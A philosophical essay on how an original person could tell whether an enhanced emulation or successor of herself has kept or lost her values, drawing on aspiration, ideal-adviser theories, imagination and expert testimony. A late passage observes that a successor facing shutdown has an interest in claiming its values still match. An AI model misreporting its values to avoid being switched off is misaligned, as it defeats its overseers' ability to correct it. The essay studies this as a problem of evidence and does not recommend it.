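An enhancement could instead improve only the emulation's abilities and leave it to learn new values for itself. An emulation might, for example, get slightly better memory and reasoning every year, and use them to read, argue with its friends and take up problems that it could not follow before. By the tenth year it may care about things that would have baffled it in the first, but at every point it could have given some reason for carrying on. This looks much more like aspiration. The emulation would still have to do the learning itself, just as Jane would still have to learn to listen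 even if a hearing aid helped her.

Calendar time matters less than it seems to. An emulation running at a thousand times normal speed could fit ten years of study into less than four days, and its friends would think it had changed suddenly. A slow change, meanwhile, is not always a person's own work. One of Callard's examples of a passive change is a woman who finds herself losing her accent over years abroad. Value drift could be just as gradual if an emulation lost its concern for other people without noticing or having any reason for it.

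In its first year, even an emulation that studied hard might have an inkling of what it would care about in its second year, but none of what it would care about in its tenth. Callard similarly accepts that students' idea of where they are going develops as they go. Each year's change could therefore be a case of aspiration, even though the original never aspired to the values its successor ended up with.

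### Telling when aspiration has gone wrong

An original who took the slow route could explain how it was reasonable to acquire values she did not at first understand. But she could not yet say whether she had kept the values she started with, and nothing in Callard's account implies that she would have. Callard says that aspirants often lose something as well as gain something. People who are fiercely attached to their independence can become wonderful parents, but they may have to stop seeing the world as independent people do. Callard compares the developing self to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, an image commonly credited to the philosopher Otto Neurath. The crew of the ship of Theseus must replace each rotting plank with one of similar shape and size, but Neurath's sailors could turn a rowboat into a trireme, or even an airplane. An original who wants her successor to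 share her values wants at least the most important ones to be preserved, as the shape of Theseus's ship is.

If the later self sets the standard, the earlier self seems to have no grounds for complaint. Callard says that aspirants hope the people they are trying to become would approve of them, rather than approving of those people in advance. Someone who has learned to love music can say that this was what she wanted all along. But the contented converts in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* could also say that they had wanted to lose love and ambition all along.

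Callard would deny that the converts had aspired to anything. She holds that people can aspire only to what is really valuable, because aspiration is a kind of learning and, as she told Marshall, "you cannot learn what is not the case". *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, gives the example of becoming a gangster, which nobody can aspire to if there is nothing of value in it. This gives her a reason not to call a bad outcome aspiration, but it does not help anyone recognise a bad outcome. A boy who admires gangsters may find older men to imitate, practise what they do, feel ashamed of his squeamishness and slowly come to see things as they do, and to him this would probably feel like learning.

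According to the magazine The Point, the philosopher Kate Manne complains that aspiration often serves "bankrupt moral values", as when people want a thinner body or a fancier degree. Callard could reply that these people know what they hope to get and so are merely ambitious. She could not say this of someone who pursues a value that they do not yet understand and that may turn out to be worthless.

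Aspirants in ordinary life can sometimes tell from their own disappointment that they have gone wrong. Callard says they know they may be left empty-handed. If Jane is still pinching herself after five years of concerts, she has some evidence that music is not for her, or that she has gone about it badly. Callard takes another example from Plato, the Athenian Alcibiades, who feels ashamed of his life whenever he listens to Socrates but goes back to living the same way as soon as he leaves. Alcibiades never becomes a lover of wisdom, as Wolfson points out, and he almost certainly knows it.

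But aspirants are disappointed only if they fall short. Someone who ends up with the wrong result and likes it will not notice the mistake. Wolfson suggests that this may have happened to Callard herself, who set out to describe a new form of rationality that may be an illusion. She presumably disagrees, but if Wolfson is right, her satisfaction with the theory is no evidence for it.

Other people are a better safeguard. Callard says that aspirants cannot confidently assess their own actions, so they submit to the judgment of others. A good teacher could tell Jane that she has learned to admire famous conductors but is still not listening to the music. With the first radically enhanced mind, however, only the successor would fully grasp the new value, so nobody else could judge whether it had understood that value correctly.

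Callard considers whether an aspirant is guided by the value itself rather than by her future self. She thinks the distinction makes little difference, because we can understand Jane's clumsy efforts as responses to music only by thinking of the full appreciation they lead to. But it matters a great deal to someone who is afraid of going wrong. If the standard is whoever Jane turns out to be, she cannot fail, but if it is music, she fails if she ends up loving only the social life of the concert hall, however happy she is. Since Callard thinks people can aspire only to what is really valuable, she should accept that a later self who has missed the value has no authority over the earlier one.

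The original may do better to borrow from self-cultivation. When Callard began to eat meat, she could check whether it had made her a better guest, because she valued hospitality both before and after. An original could likewise judge her enhancement by her most important values. She might be open to whatever a greater mind finds in mathematics or music, but decide beforehand that the enhancement has gone wrong if her successor no longer cares whether her daughter is happy. Callard says that aspirants do not make their pursuit conditional on how well the new value fits with their other values, but they could surely make an exception for a few of those values. Jane, for example, would presumably give up music if it were making her cruel.

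But the successor might not agree that it had failed the test. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tries to show Alcibiades that he really wants wisdom and virtue when he says he wants to rule the world. Callard, who discusses the case with Marshall, thinks that a new desire can be the fullest expression of an old one. A successor that hardly ever spoke to the daughter might likewise say that the original's love for her had really called for this. The original would then have to decide whether the successor understood that love better than she did, or had stopped loving the girl and found a clever excuse.

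## Is a wiser version of oneself an authority on what one values?

People sometimes reach for things they do not want. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol he has mistaken for gin. Someone who takes the bottle away helps him get what he wants. The successor's disagreements with the original might be similar. If it pursued different things only because it better understood what she already cared about, she would have no more reason to object than the man would to losing the bottle.

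One family of theories supports this hope. On these theories, what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for her. The philosopher Connie Rosati, who criticises them, calls them ideal-adviser accounts. If one of them is true, and the successor is close enough to being the original's ideal adviser, the original should defer to the successor even when she cannot see its point.

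### From Mill's judges to Lewis's imagination

J. S. Mill gave a simple version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is better, he said, we should ask people who have experienced both, and accept the one that all or almost all of them prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. Mill expected these judges to choose a human life over even a contented pig's. If the pig disagreed, he said, it was because it knew only its own side of the question. Sobel (2009) says in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this test helped to inspire later theories by Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and many others.

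Mill's test lets people who have lived both lives judge which is better. It works only if they prefer one life because they know more about it, and not because the change gave them new tastes. The successor looks like a competent judge because it has lived as the original and as itself. Paul's vampires look competent for the same reason, since they were once human, but they may prefer being vampires only because their tastes changed.

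In 1986 Peter Railton replaced the judge with an adviser. He defined a person's good as what that person would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

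The adviser has to say what it wants for the actual person, not for itself. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. That self would like to spend the evening on mathematics, but the labourer would get nothing out of it, so a sensible adviser would want something else for him. Similarly, the successor's own habits may be a poor guide to what it thinks the original should do. If it never goes to concerts but tells an unenhanced copy of her to keep attending them, it may only have lost its own interest in human music.

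Shemmer points out, however, that a person may want something for someone else because it serves the person's own goals. For example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which would be good for John. Full information does not make an adviser kind, and Railton cannot simply require the adviser to be benevolent. Being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and his theory was supposed to explain what is good for someone. A successor, unlike an imaginary adviser, may also have plans that depend on what the original does.

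David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes wants them without valuing them. Something is a value for people, in Lewis's theory, if they would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means knowing as vividly as possible what it would be like. Sobel notes that Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every truth. According to Paul, nobody can have this acquaintance with a transformative experience beforehand. But Lewis's theory concerns only what people would value if they had this acquaintance, so it doesn't require anyone to have it.

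### Goods that nobody can appreciate yet

In an essay on transhumanist values, Nick Bostrom used Lewis's theory to answer people who fear that radical enhancement would mean abandoning what they care about. If Lewis is right, some of a person's present values may be things she has never heard of. She may be unable to appreciate them because humans lack the senses or powers of thought needed to become acquainted with them. An enhanced successor that devoted itself to such a thing would then be serving values the person already had.

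Bostrom's argument is convincing when only ignorance keeps someone from appreciating something. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want to, but would love it if she tried it. It makes sense to say that pineapple already suits her, because she would like it with the tongue she has now. Cats, however, cannot taste sugar because one of their sweet-receptor genes does not work. If a vet repaired the gene and the cat took to pineapple, it would be odd to say that pineapple had suited the cat all along. The more an engineer has to change the original person before she can appreciate something, the odder it is to say that it already suited her.

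With enough changes, the original could come to appreciate anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in a 2021 essay by asking what an ant would value if it had full information. An engineer could perhaps start with an ant and build something godlike, but it is hard to see why the result would have any authority over what is good for ants. Bostrom can reply that human beings, unlike ants, already reflect on what to value, and that he claims only that our values may extend to goods we cannot yet appreciate. Even this modest claim means that the original cannot conclude that her successor has lost her values just because she finds its pursuits baffling.

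In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI. He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he explains that he wanted a procedure a computer could at least approximate. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, separate the person's wants from their beliefs, and replace those beliefs with its own better ones. It would then give water to someone about to drink bleach by mistake. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the AI would act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would want the same thing. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but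 perhaps not on the best pizza topping. With only one person, there is no such consensus to find, so *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes simulating many versions of that person, extrapolated along different paths, and letting them vote.

### Can one mind compare all its possible lives?

An ideal adviser has to appreciate very different lives and say which is best. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that no adviser could do this, and that the approach is therefore unworkable.

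The adviser would have to live the lives, not just read about them. Sobel wrote of "revelatory experiences", after which people feel the importance of facts they already knew. A man may know the figures for child mortality but feel how much they matter only when his own child is ill. Villiger counts Sobel and Rosati among the philosophers who had noticed such effects before Paul. Sobel considered two ways the adviser might live the lives.

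In the *serial* version, the wiser self lives the person's possible lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones, but these memories change what she experiences. Sobel points out that once the wiser self has had several first kisses, she cannot experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, if President Kennedy is assassinated in twenty of the lives, she will be shocked only the first time.

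The *amnesia* version is meant to solve this problem. The adviser forgets everything else when she enters a life and gets all her memories back at the end, so she experiences each first kiss as her first. But while she is a nun she cannot compare the convent with anything else, and her opinion of it then may conflict with her later opinion as a racing driver. When her memories return, she has to settle the conflict from some point of view, and it is unclear which one is right. To someone who also remembers racing, the convent may seem dull in a way it never did to the nun.

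Stephen Campbell offers one reply in a 2006 thesis, which is discussed in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern. Campbell compares the adviser to someone who has very vivid dreams and remembers them accurately on waking. She could relive any two lives as often as she liked and say which had felt better. People likewise compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream without difficulty, though nobody can fully taste both at once. This answers a narrower question well, since Campbell wants to rank lives only by how satisfying they are to live. He accepts that the most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, which most advisers would not want for anyone. Once the adviser has to say which life she *wants* for someone, her answer depends on her own values again.

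Gwern objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard that no way of judging lives could meet. In the discussion below the outline, one reader imagines Alice and Bob, who each live for a single day, Alice reading a good book and Bob being beaten up by baboons. We can tell that Alice had the better life without living either. Another reader suggests that some pairs of lives have no ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

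These replies show that we can still make many easy comparisons despite Sobel's argument, but the original's question is seldom as easy as the case of Alice and Bob. Her successor will remember her life much as the serial adviser would, with everything that has happened since in mind. It may recall an evening with her friends as three hours of slow conversation, when for her it was the best part of the week. If the successor is a copy, she can at least tell it what it has forgotten about the evening, but she cannot judge its new pleasures, so neither of them is a fully competent judge in Mill's sense.

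Yudkowsky doubts that living a life always puts someone in a better position to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want an adviser to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would prefer to use his present values to judge his future experiences, including the experience of satisfying new desires. This rule would protect the original person from an adviser who had, in effect, become addicted to something through enhancement. But the adviser would also find it harder to tell her that her present values were mistaken.

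Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known far better lives might think the actual person so limited that she would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that such an adviser would be making a familiar mistake. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so the adviser might be judging how much it would lose by going back rather than how good the life is for the person living it. Another contributor to the discussion thinks the adviser would instead recommend raising the person to its own level. That recommendation would not reassure someone who wanted to stay as she was.

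### Why should the original listen?

Rosati argued in 1995 that even if an adviser could compare every life, its advice might have no claim on the person who received it. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser would need to feel for her friends to understand how much this hurts them, and it will want her to be gentler. But she may not share that feeling, and she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order for dessert.

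According to Shemmer, Rosati also worries that the changes needed to inform someone fully might give her character traits that no adviser should have. The woman could reasonably say that the adviser was not really her. But Rosati would accept the adviser's authority, even if the two were not the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its point of view addressed the concerns that led the woman to want a better-informed opinion. On this standard, if the woman hoped that greater intelligence would teach her to be a better friend, she has much more reason to listen to an adviser that explains how than to one that tells her friendship is a waste of time.

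Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that people's motives include their ideals for themselves. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to something she already cares about. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest adviser, who knows everything the person is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. Such an adviser would be easier to recognise as oneself, but wouldn't help with radical enhancement, because the purpose of radical enhancement is to know things the original person is not capable of knowing.

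Shemmer imagines an adviser that goes through a religious conversion, which is reasonable given what it has learned but not required by it. The adviser wants the person it advises to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for him to do so just because his adviser did. Shemmer proposes that an adviser should give only advice that it could in principle justify to someone the person has good reason to trust, even if the person could not follow the justification himself. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent way to read Railton's theory, but he also argues that the result does not match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

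It helps with the original's problem because it separates changes of mind that the evidence requires from those the evidence merely permits. If anyone with the original's values would change their mind on learning what the successor has learned, the original should take the successor's disagreement very seriously. If some people with those values would learn the same things and not change their minds, the successor's change may be no more binding on her than the conversion.

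### Many ways of being well informed

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer well-informed desires to people's actual desires. We change the battery in a watch because there is a right time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be nothing for her desires to get right.

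Sobel answers that they can be right or wrong about what her options are like. In a careful ice cream tasting, people might clean their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. These precautions help them taste the flavours properly, even though nobody thinks there is a correct favourite apart from what each taster likes. Similarly, a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing how badly they are suited, wants a marriage she cannot have with him. If she learns the truth and stops wanting to marry him, she has corrected a mistake.

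Sobel's answer also gives a good account of how a successor could correct the original. The successor would have to want different things because it saw more accurately what they were like. But we can learn what a taster likes from a tasting only if her tongue stays the same. If someone altered it halfway through, her new favourite would not show what she had liked before.

J. David Velleman argued that fully informing someone would alter the mind she judges with. No human being can know everything, so her mind would have to change a great deal before she could. There may be many ways to change it, and she might want different things depending on which changes were made. In that case, the question of what she would want if she knew everything has no single answer, and choosing one set of changes to settle it looks arbitrary.

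Carlsmith develops this worry at length, although some version of the ideal-adviser view has long been his best guess about value. Suppose people had a single goal written in one place in their heads. An engineer could give them any amount of knowledge and check that the goal was still there. But nobody would need an adviser to find out what such people valued, because we could read the goal directly. Carlsmith thinks real human values are a tangle of desires, habits and second thoughts, which the adviser is supposed to make coherent. We cannot tell the adviser to preserve a person's coherent values, because the person does not have any yet.

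Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate, mirror-like machines that compute something he has no concept for. It says this something is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. He is more drawn to a world of happy puppies, but it tells him that would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that created it, but that doesn't by itself show that it is right, since a brainwashed man would also agree with his brainwashers.

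His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is not obvious whether an altruist's ideal adviser should have read it. Anyone who has will say that it opened their eyes. We could exclude influences that would have worked whatever their content, such as an orator who could convince us of anything. That rule would also exclude the way people become attached to their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It would still allow the novel, which works because of what it says.

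Somebody therefore has to decide which changes count as learning, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can do so without making a value judgement. A woman who knows every fact about how her friend cheated a stranger may still be torn between loyalty and fairness, so the seemingly neutral requirement of full information doesn't tell her what to do. She could use her present preferences to choose a procedure for resolving the conflict, but she may be torn about that too, and those preferences may be mistaken. Yudkowsky's appeal to the people we wish we were has a similar weakness. Carlsmith imagines a woman who wants her colleague to suffer and wishes that she did not. Most of us hope she will follow the wish, but it is a desire like the other one. Her approval afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either, since brainwashing could also produce it.

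The best reply is that most reasonable ways of idealising a person may lead to similar values. Carlsmith accepts that they might. He thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so he can be confident that these would be mistakes for him, even if those selves disagreed about much else. An emulated person could partly test for agreement by having several copies of herself enhanced in different ways. If the copies that improved their memory first became devoted parents, and those that improved their reasoning first lost interest in their children, she would know that greater intelligence did not by itself support either result. If all the copies agreed, she would have some evidence that the change in their values was a correction, though a flaw shared by all the enhancements could also make them agree.

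Carlsmith concludes that nobody has to accept the authority of a hypothetical self. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith would rather consult a patient ghost, which could go anywhere and see other people's lives vividly but would not be much cleverer than he is. On his view, wiser selves are advisers, and each person has to choose how far to trust them. He is therefore less deferential than Callard, whose aspirants let their later selves set the standard. He does not deny that people can be wrong about the means to what they want, so the man with the petrol should still listen.

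### A successor that gives up its friends

Suppose the original has had the same friends for thirty years. She lends them money, sits with them in hospital and takes their side in quarrels, sometimes when they are in the wrong. An engineer enhances a copy of her, and within a month the successor stops returning the friends' calls. It says it has seen through loyalty, which it describes as a habit that helped small bands of apes survive. The original wants to know whether this is a *correction*, meaning the successor understands better what she cared about, or a *replacement*, meaning it now cares about something else.

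The explanation about apes may well be true, but it doesn't help much, because evolution probably also shaped curiosity and the love of children. If the successor is as curious as ever, this history cannot be its whole reason for dropping loyalty. The origin of a value matters more when the person herself would object to it. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and who would reject her passion if she realised this. The original can ask herself now whether she would reject her loyalty because of its origin. Many people who believe that friendship has an evolutionary history still visit their friends in hospital.

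Other features of the case would tell her more:

| What is true of the successor | What it suggests | What the original could observe |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned a fact that would also change her mind | Correction | The fact itself, if the successor tells her where to look |
| It still wants the friends to do well, and thinks her loyalty was harming them | Correction | Whether it does anything for them, but perhaps not whether it is right about the harm |
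| It has settled a conflict in the direction she was already leaning | Correction | Her own earlier doubts, if she wrote them down |
| It lost the feeling first and found the reasons later | Replacement | The order of events, if the engineer kept good records |
| Its reasons count equally against things it still cares about | Replacement | Its answers when she points this out |
| Copies enhanced in a different order kept their friends | Replacement, or at least not a required correction | The other copies, if anyone has made them |
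| It has understood something about friendship that she has no concept for | Correction | Only its word |

The first row is the easiest to check. If one friend has been forging her signature on cheques, the successor can show her the cheques, and she will probably stop lending him money too. But the successor would need another reason for dropping the other three friends.

The second row takes longer to check. Suppose the successor says that her loans were paying for a friend's gambling, and that the kindest thing it could do was stop lending. It might be right, and she might not be able to tell. But if it cares about him, it should help him in other ways, such as finding him treatment or answering the phone when he has a stroke. If it does nothing for any of the four over several years, its claim that it stopped out of kindness becomes hard to believe.

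She can also use Railton's distinction and ask what her successor wants for her. Suppose it tells her to keep her friends because they make her happy. This suggests that it still wishes her well and may only have outgrown their company. But her loyalty was never just a way of making herself happy. She would have sat with a friend in hospital on a night when she would much rather have been at home. If her successor would not do the same, it has lost part of what she valued, even if its advice to her is good.

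The records in the fourth row would be better evidence than anything the successor says. If the feeling disappeared on the night the engineer changed the emulation's emotional responses, and the emulation first thought of the argument about apes a week later, the argument did not cause the change. It might still be a good argument, so she should judge it on its merits, as she would a stranger's.

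Some changes would neither correct her values nor replace them. She may have been evenly torn between loyalty and fairness, with nothing in her values to decide between them. A successor that firmly favored fairness would not have corrected a mistake, since she had made none, or replaced her values, since she already valued fairness. If Carlsmith is right, she has nothing further to discover here and has to decide whether to adopt the successor's answer.

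Bostrom's argument depends on the last row. Her successor may have found something in friendship, or beyond it, that she would love if she could grasp it, and that makes her kind of loyalty look like a child's. The successor could not explain this in terms she understands, and one that had merely stopped caring about its friends might sincerely tell her the same thing.

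## Does being unable to imagine a mind prevent one from judging its values?

If a successor drops its friends for a reason it cannot explain, the original has nothing to go on but its word. A sceptic might say that she is in this position with all its values, because she cannot imagine being such a mind. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The original cannot know what it is like to be the successor.
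2. Nobody can grasp what a mind values without knowing what it is like to be that mind.
3. Nobody can tell whether two sets of values match without grasping both.
4. So the original cannot tell whether the successor's values match her own.

The conclusion follows only if "know what it is like" means the same thing in both premises that use it. A man who has broken his wrist knows roughly what it is like to break a leg, but he would have to break one to know exactly. If the original lacks only exact knowledge of the successor's life, and rough knowledge is enough to grasp the successor's values, the argument fails. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* examines an objection of this kind to Paul's argument about choice and concludes that the replies to the objection save at best some instances of Paul's argument.

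### How far imagination can reach

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, because we can only add to, subtract from or modify our own experiences, and none of this would be enough. In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) thinks that this process, which she calls imaginative scaffolding, lets people imagine much more than they suppose. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out what it would be like to hike to one. Someone without children could start from the love she feels for her parents, her friends and her dog, and build towards imagining a parent's love.

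Kind treats imagining as a skill, so the fact that most people fail to imagine something shows little about whether it can be imagined. Most people can't fold themselves into a glass box 20 inches on its longest side, but she once watched a street performer five feet eight inches tall do it in London. She suspects that most people who find parental love unimaginable gave up after a few minutes, whereas her son practised a table tennis serve hundreds of times, perhaps thousands, before he could do it one time in three.

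Her most useful example here is Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs equipment for handling cattle. Grandin takes a "cow's eye view" and imagines how each design would work with different breeds and in different weather. Cattle handlers doubted her designs, but the equipment worked as she had predicted. This is good evidence that she could tell how cattle would react, but weaker evidence that she knew what it was like to be a cow. She also had a good deal in common with the animals, such as eyesight and fear.

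When Kind has given talks on the subject, audience members have occasionally said that they worked hard at imagining parental love before having children, and got it about right. But they said this after becoming parents, so they may have remembered what they imagined as more accurate than it was.

Arpaly is more pessimistic in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*. She thinks human imagination is weak and that people trust it far too much. For decades she believed that anyone who claimed to be full after a salad was lying, because she could not imagine feeling that way. She calls this *runaway simulation*, in which people sensibly start by assuming that others feel as they would, but then keep assuming it whatever the evidence. Arpaly volunteered for some years talking to people with mood disorders. Their most common complaint was that a spouse or parent thought they were pretending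 to be depressed, and some families went on thinking so even after a suicide attempt.

An original could easily make the same mistake. If her successor said it no longer felt lonely, she might decide it was hiding something, since she would be lonely in its place. Or she might assume the successor still loved her friends, because she could not imagine that she would ever stop loving them.

According to Arpaly, desires that one does not have are among the hardest things to imagine, partly because desires affect what people notice. She loves owls, so she has noticed that the word "knowledge" contains "owl". Someone only imagining a love of owls would probably miss this. Even with a complete list of her successor's desires, an original would still miss much of what those desires led it to notice.

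Both philosophers make an exception for missing senses. Arpaly describes a rich person who is surprised to learn that a poor child in America can fail a course because her parents cannot afford crayons. He already knew that crayons cost money and that some school projects require them, so he could have worked it out. A person blind from birth has no such facts from which to work out what red looks like. Kind also doubts that anyone could imagine having an electric or magnetic sense. She is less sure about Mary in her black-and-white room, because of a suggestion by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Trained musicians can imagine a chord they have never heard if someone tells them the notes, whereas untrained listeners tend to hear a chord as a single sound. If colours also have parts that nobody has noticed yet, which Kind admits is a big "if", Mary might be able to imagine red by combining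 experiences she has had.

An original could probably use scaffolding to imagine a successor that thought faster or remembered more, but she could not use it to imagine one with a wholly new kind of feeling, which would be like a sense she lacked. New concepts may be more like chords, made of parts she already has. Mathematicians usually define their concepts in terms of simpler ones, so she might have all the parts of a new concept and still be unable to hold enough of them in mind at once. Ismael (2019) points out in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* that most ignorance about future lives is a matter of degree. Someone choosing between Tucson and New York does not know exactly what either life would be like, but she has some idea of both. The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of some successors and only partly true of others.

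Being able to imagine the successor would not settle what it valued, either, because a successor whose life was easy to picture might still have very different values from the original. Ismael observes that how deeply people change is not proportional to how new their experiences are. A book that a thirteen-year-old girl picks up while waiting for her mother in a grocery store may change her world. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, describes familiar kinds of experience that transform people because of something about the person who has them.

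### Knowing values from the outside

Suppose a woman deaf from birth has to decide who should get her dead brother's violin. She remembers that he turned down £40,000 for it when he was behind with his rent. He used to say that an instrument is wasted if nobody plays it, so she knows he would not have wanted it in a bank vault. When she asked why he had lent it to a clumsy student instead of a careful collector, he said the student practised every day. A nephew would sell the violin, and a niece would play it. Although the woman has never heard music, she can tell that her brother's values are closer to the niece's than to the nephew's.

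She knows this from his choices, reasons and explanations, and she needs all three. The choice alone would fit other values, since he might have refused the money out of stubbornness. His reasons let her predict what he would have wanted in situations that never came up. But if two good violinists asked for the instrument, and her brother would have chosen between them by their tone, she could not make that choice herself.

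Paul might object that the sister is missing the best evidence. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, she says that the natural way to understand someone with alien beliefs is to simulate their experience, which she compares to watching the film from a camera on a skier's helmet. Her example is an Israeli who tries to take a Palestinian's point of view. If he succeeds, he learns what the other person cares about and why, and he may even be able to predict what that person would prefer in circumstances new to them both. This is a good reason to try to empathise with people, but it does not show that empathy is the only way to find out what they value.

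Elsewhere, Paul allows that there is another way. In *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*, she imagines a woman who cannot tell whether she should have a child, so she does what a scientific expert advises. If the expert is right, Paul says, the woman can gain knowledge about herself by deferring. But she lacks understanding, because she cannot project herself into the life she is choosing, and Paul thinks this is a real loss. Still, an original who knew what her successor valued might know enough to compare its values with hers, even if she did not understand from the inside why it held them. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Empathy and transformative experience without the first person point of view*, arguing that we can explain even empathy without appealing to a first-person point of view.

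The sceptic has a better case when a mind values an experience. If the successor valued a feeling that the original could not have, the original might learn how much the successor would give up for that feeling, but never what the feeling was. She would know that she had not consciously valued it before, but not whether it had grown out of something she did value, as a love of opera may grow out of a love of singing.

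### The risk of seeing too much

A device might give the original the knowledge the sceptic demands by letting her take up the successor's point of view completely for an hour and then return to her own. Paul's paper on empathy explains why the original might be wise to refuse to use it.

Paul begins with people who guard against temptations they know will be bad for them. Someone who cannot resist ice cream keeps none in the house, and Ulysses has himself tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens. Paul is interested in cases where people lack this knowledge. To assess some evidence fairly, a person may have to do something that permanently changes her highest-order preferences (her preferences about what to prefer) and perhaps also how she judges evidence. Beforehand she cannot tell whether the change would enlighten or corrupt her, and afterwards she would judge it by her new standards.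 Paul uses this to explain why religious believers and sceptics can reach a standoff in which neither is willing to take up the other's point of view.

If the original came back from her hour convinced that the successor was right about friendship, her conviction would be no better evidence than the conviction of Paul's vampires. The sceptic says that she cannot judge the successor's values without knowing what it is like to be the successor, but fully acquiring that knowledge might leave her unable to judge on behalf of the person she had been.

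The original could try something less than the full experience. In Paul's paper on the structure of empathy, the god Zeus wants to understand how the world looks to Hera, so he has to represent her point of view inside his own and keep in mind that it is hers. Novelists do much the same when they write about murderers, usually without coming to share the murderers' values. An original who kept her own standards while doing this would be safer, but she would learn less because she would miss whatever made the successor's standards convincing to it.

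Webb and Rosenbaum, in *Unbound Odysseus*, deny that full empathy must be paradoxical, and they use psychoanalysis to explain why people both seek and fear being transformed. By their account, Paul also sees a case for openness, which calls for "a sense of playfulness and optimism". It is easier to be playful about a change that can be undone. An emulation might send a copy of itself to use the device while the original stayed unchanged. When the copy returned, however, its mind would be altered too, and the original would have to decide whether to trust what it said.

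### Judging an expert without being one

People often have to judge minds that know things they do not. A juror may hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell down and be unable to follow either one's calculations. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert more than another. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

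Novices usually cannot check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other ignores objections to his own view. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, though he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. This matters a great deal to the original, because her successor may be the best debater she has ever met. She learns very little from its winning an argument if it could have won on either side.

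An expert's interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A successor has a stronger interest than any drug company if it knows that the original can switch it off and will do so if she thinks its values have changed.

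The original might ask several enhanced copies instead of one. Goldman shows that agreement adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent of one another. Suppose that a copy whose values still match the original's would say so 95 per cent of the time, and that a copy whose values have changed would say they match 50 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. If the original starts out thinking that a match is as likely as not, one such report raises her probability to about 66 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that either all the copies' values match hers or none do. A second report from an independent copy then raises the probability to about 78 per cent:

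(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.78

But if the second copy simply repeats what the first one says, its agreement leaves the probability at 66 per cent. The same is true if the second copy sometimes disagrees, but is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right. Copies of one person, enhanced by the same engineer, may be far from independent.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot tell whether an expert's answer is correct when it is given may be able to check it later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Someone who makes many such predictions and is always right must know something that other people do not. A successor could show in this way that it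 knew more than the original about eclipses, diseases and bridges.

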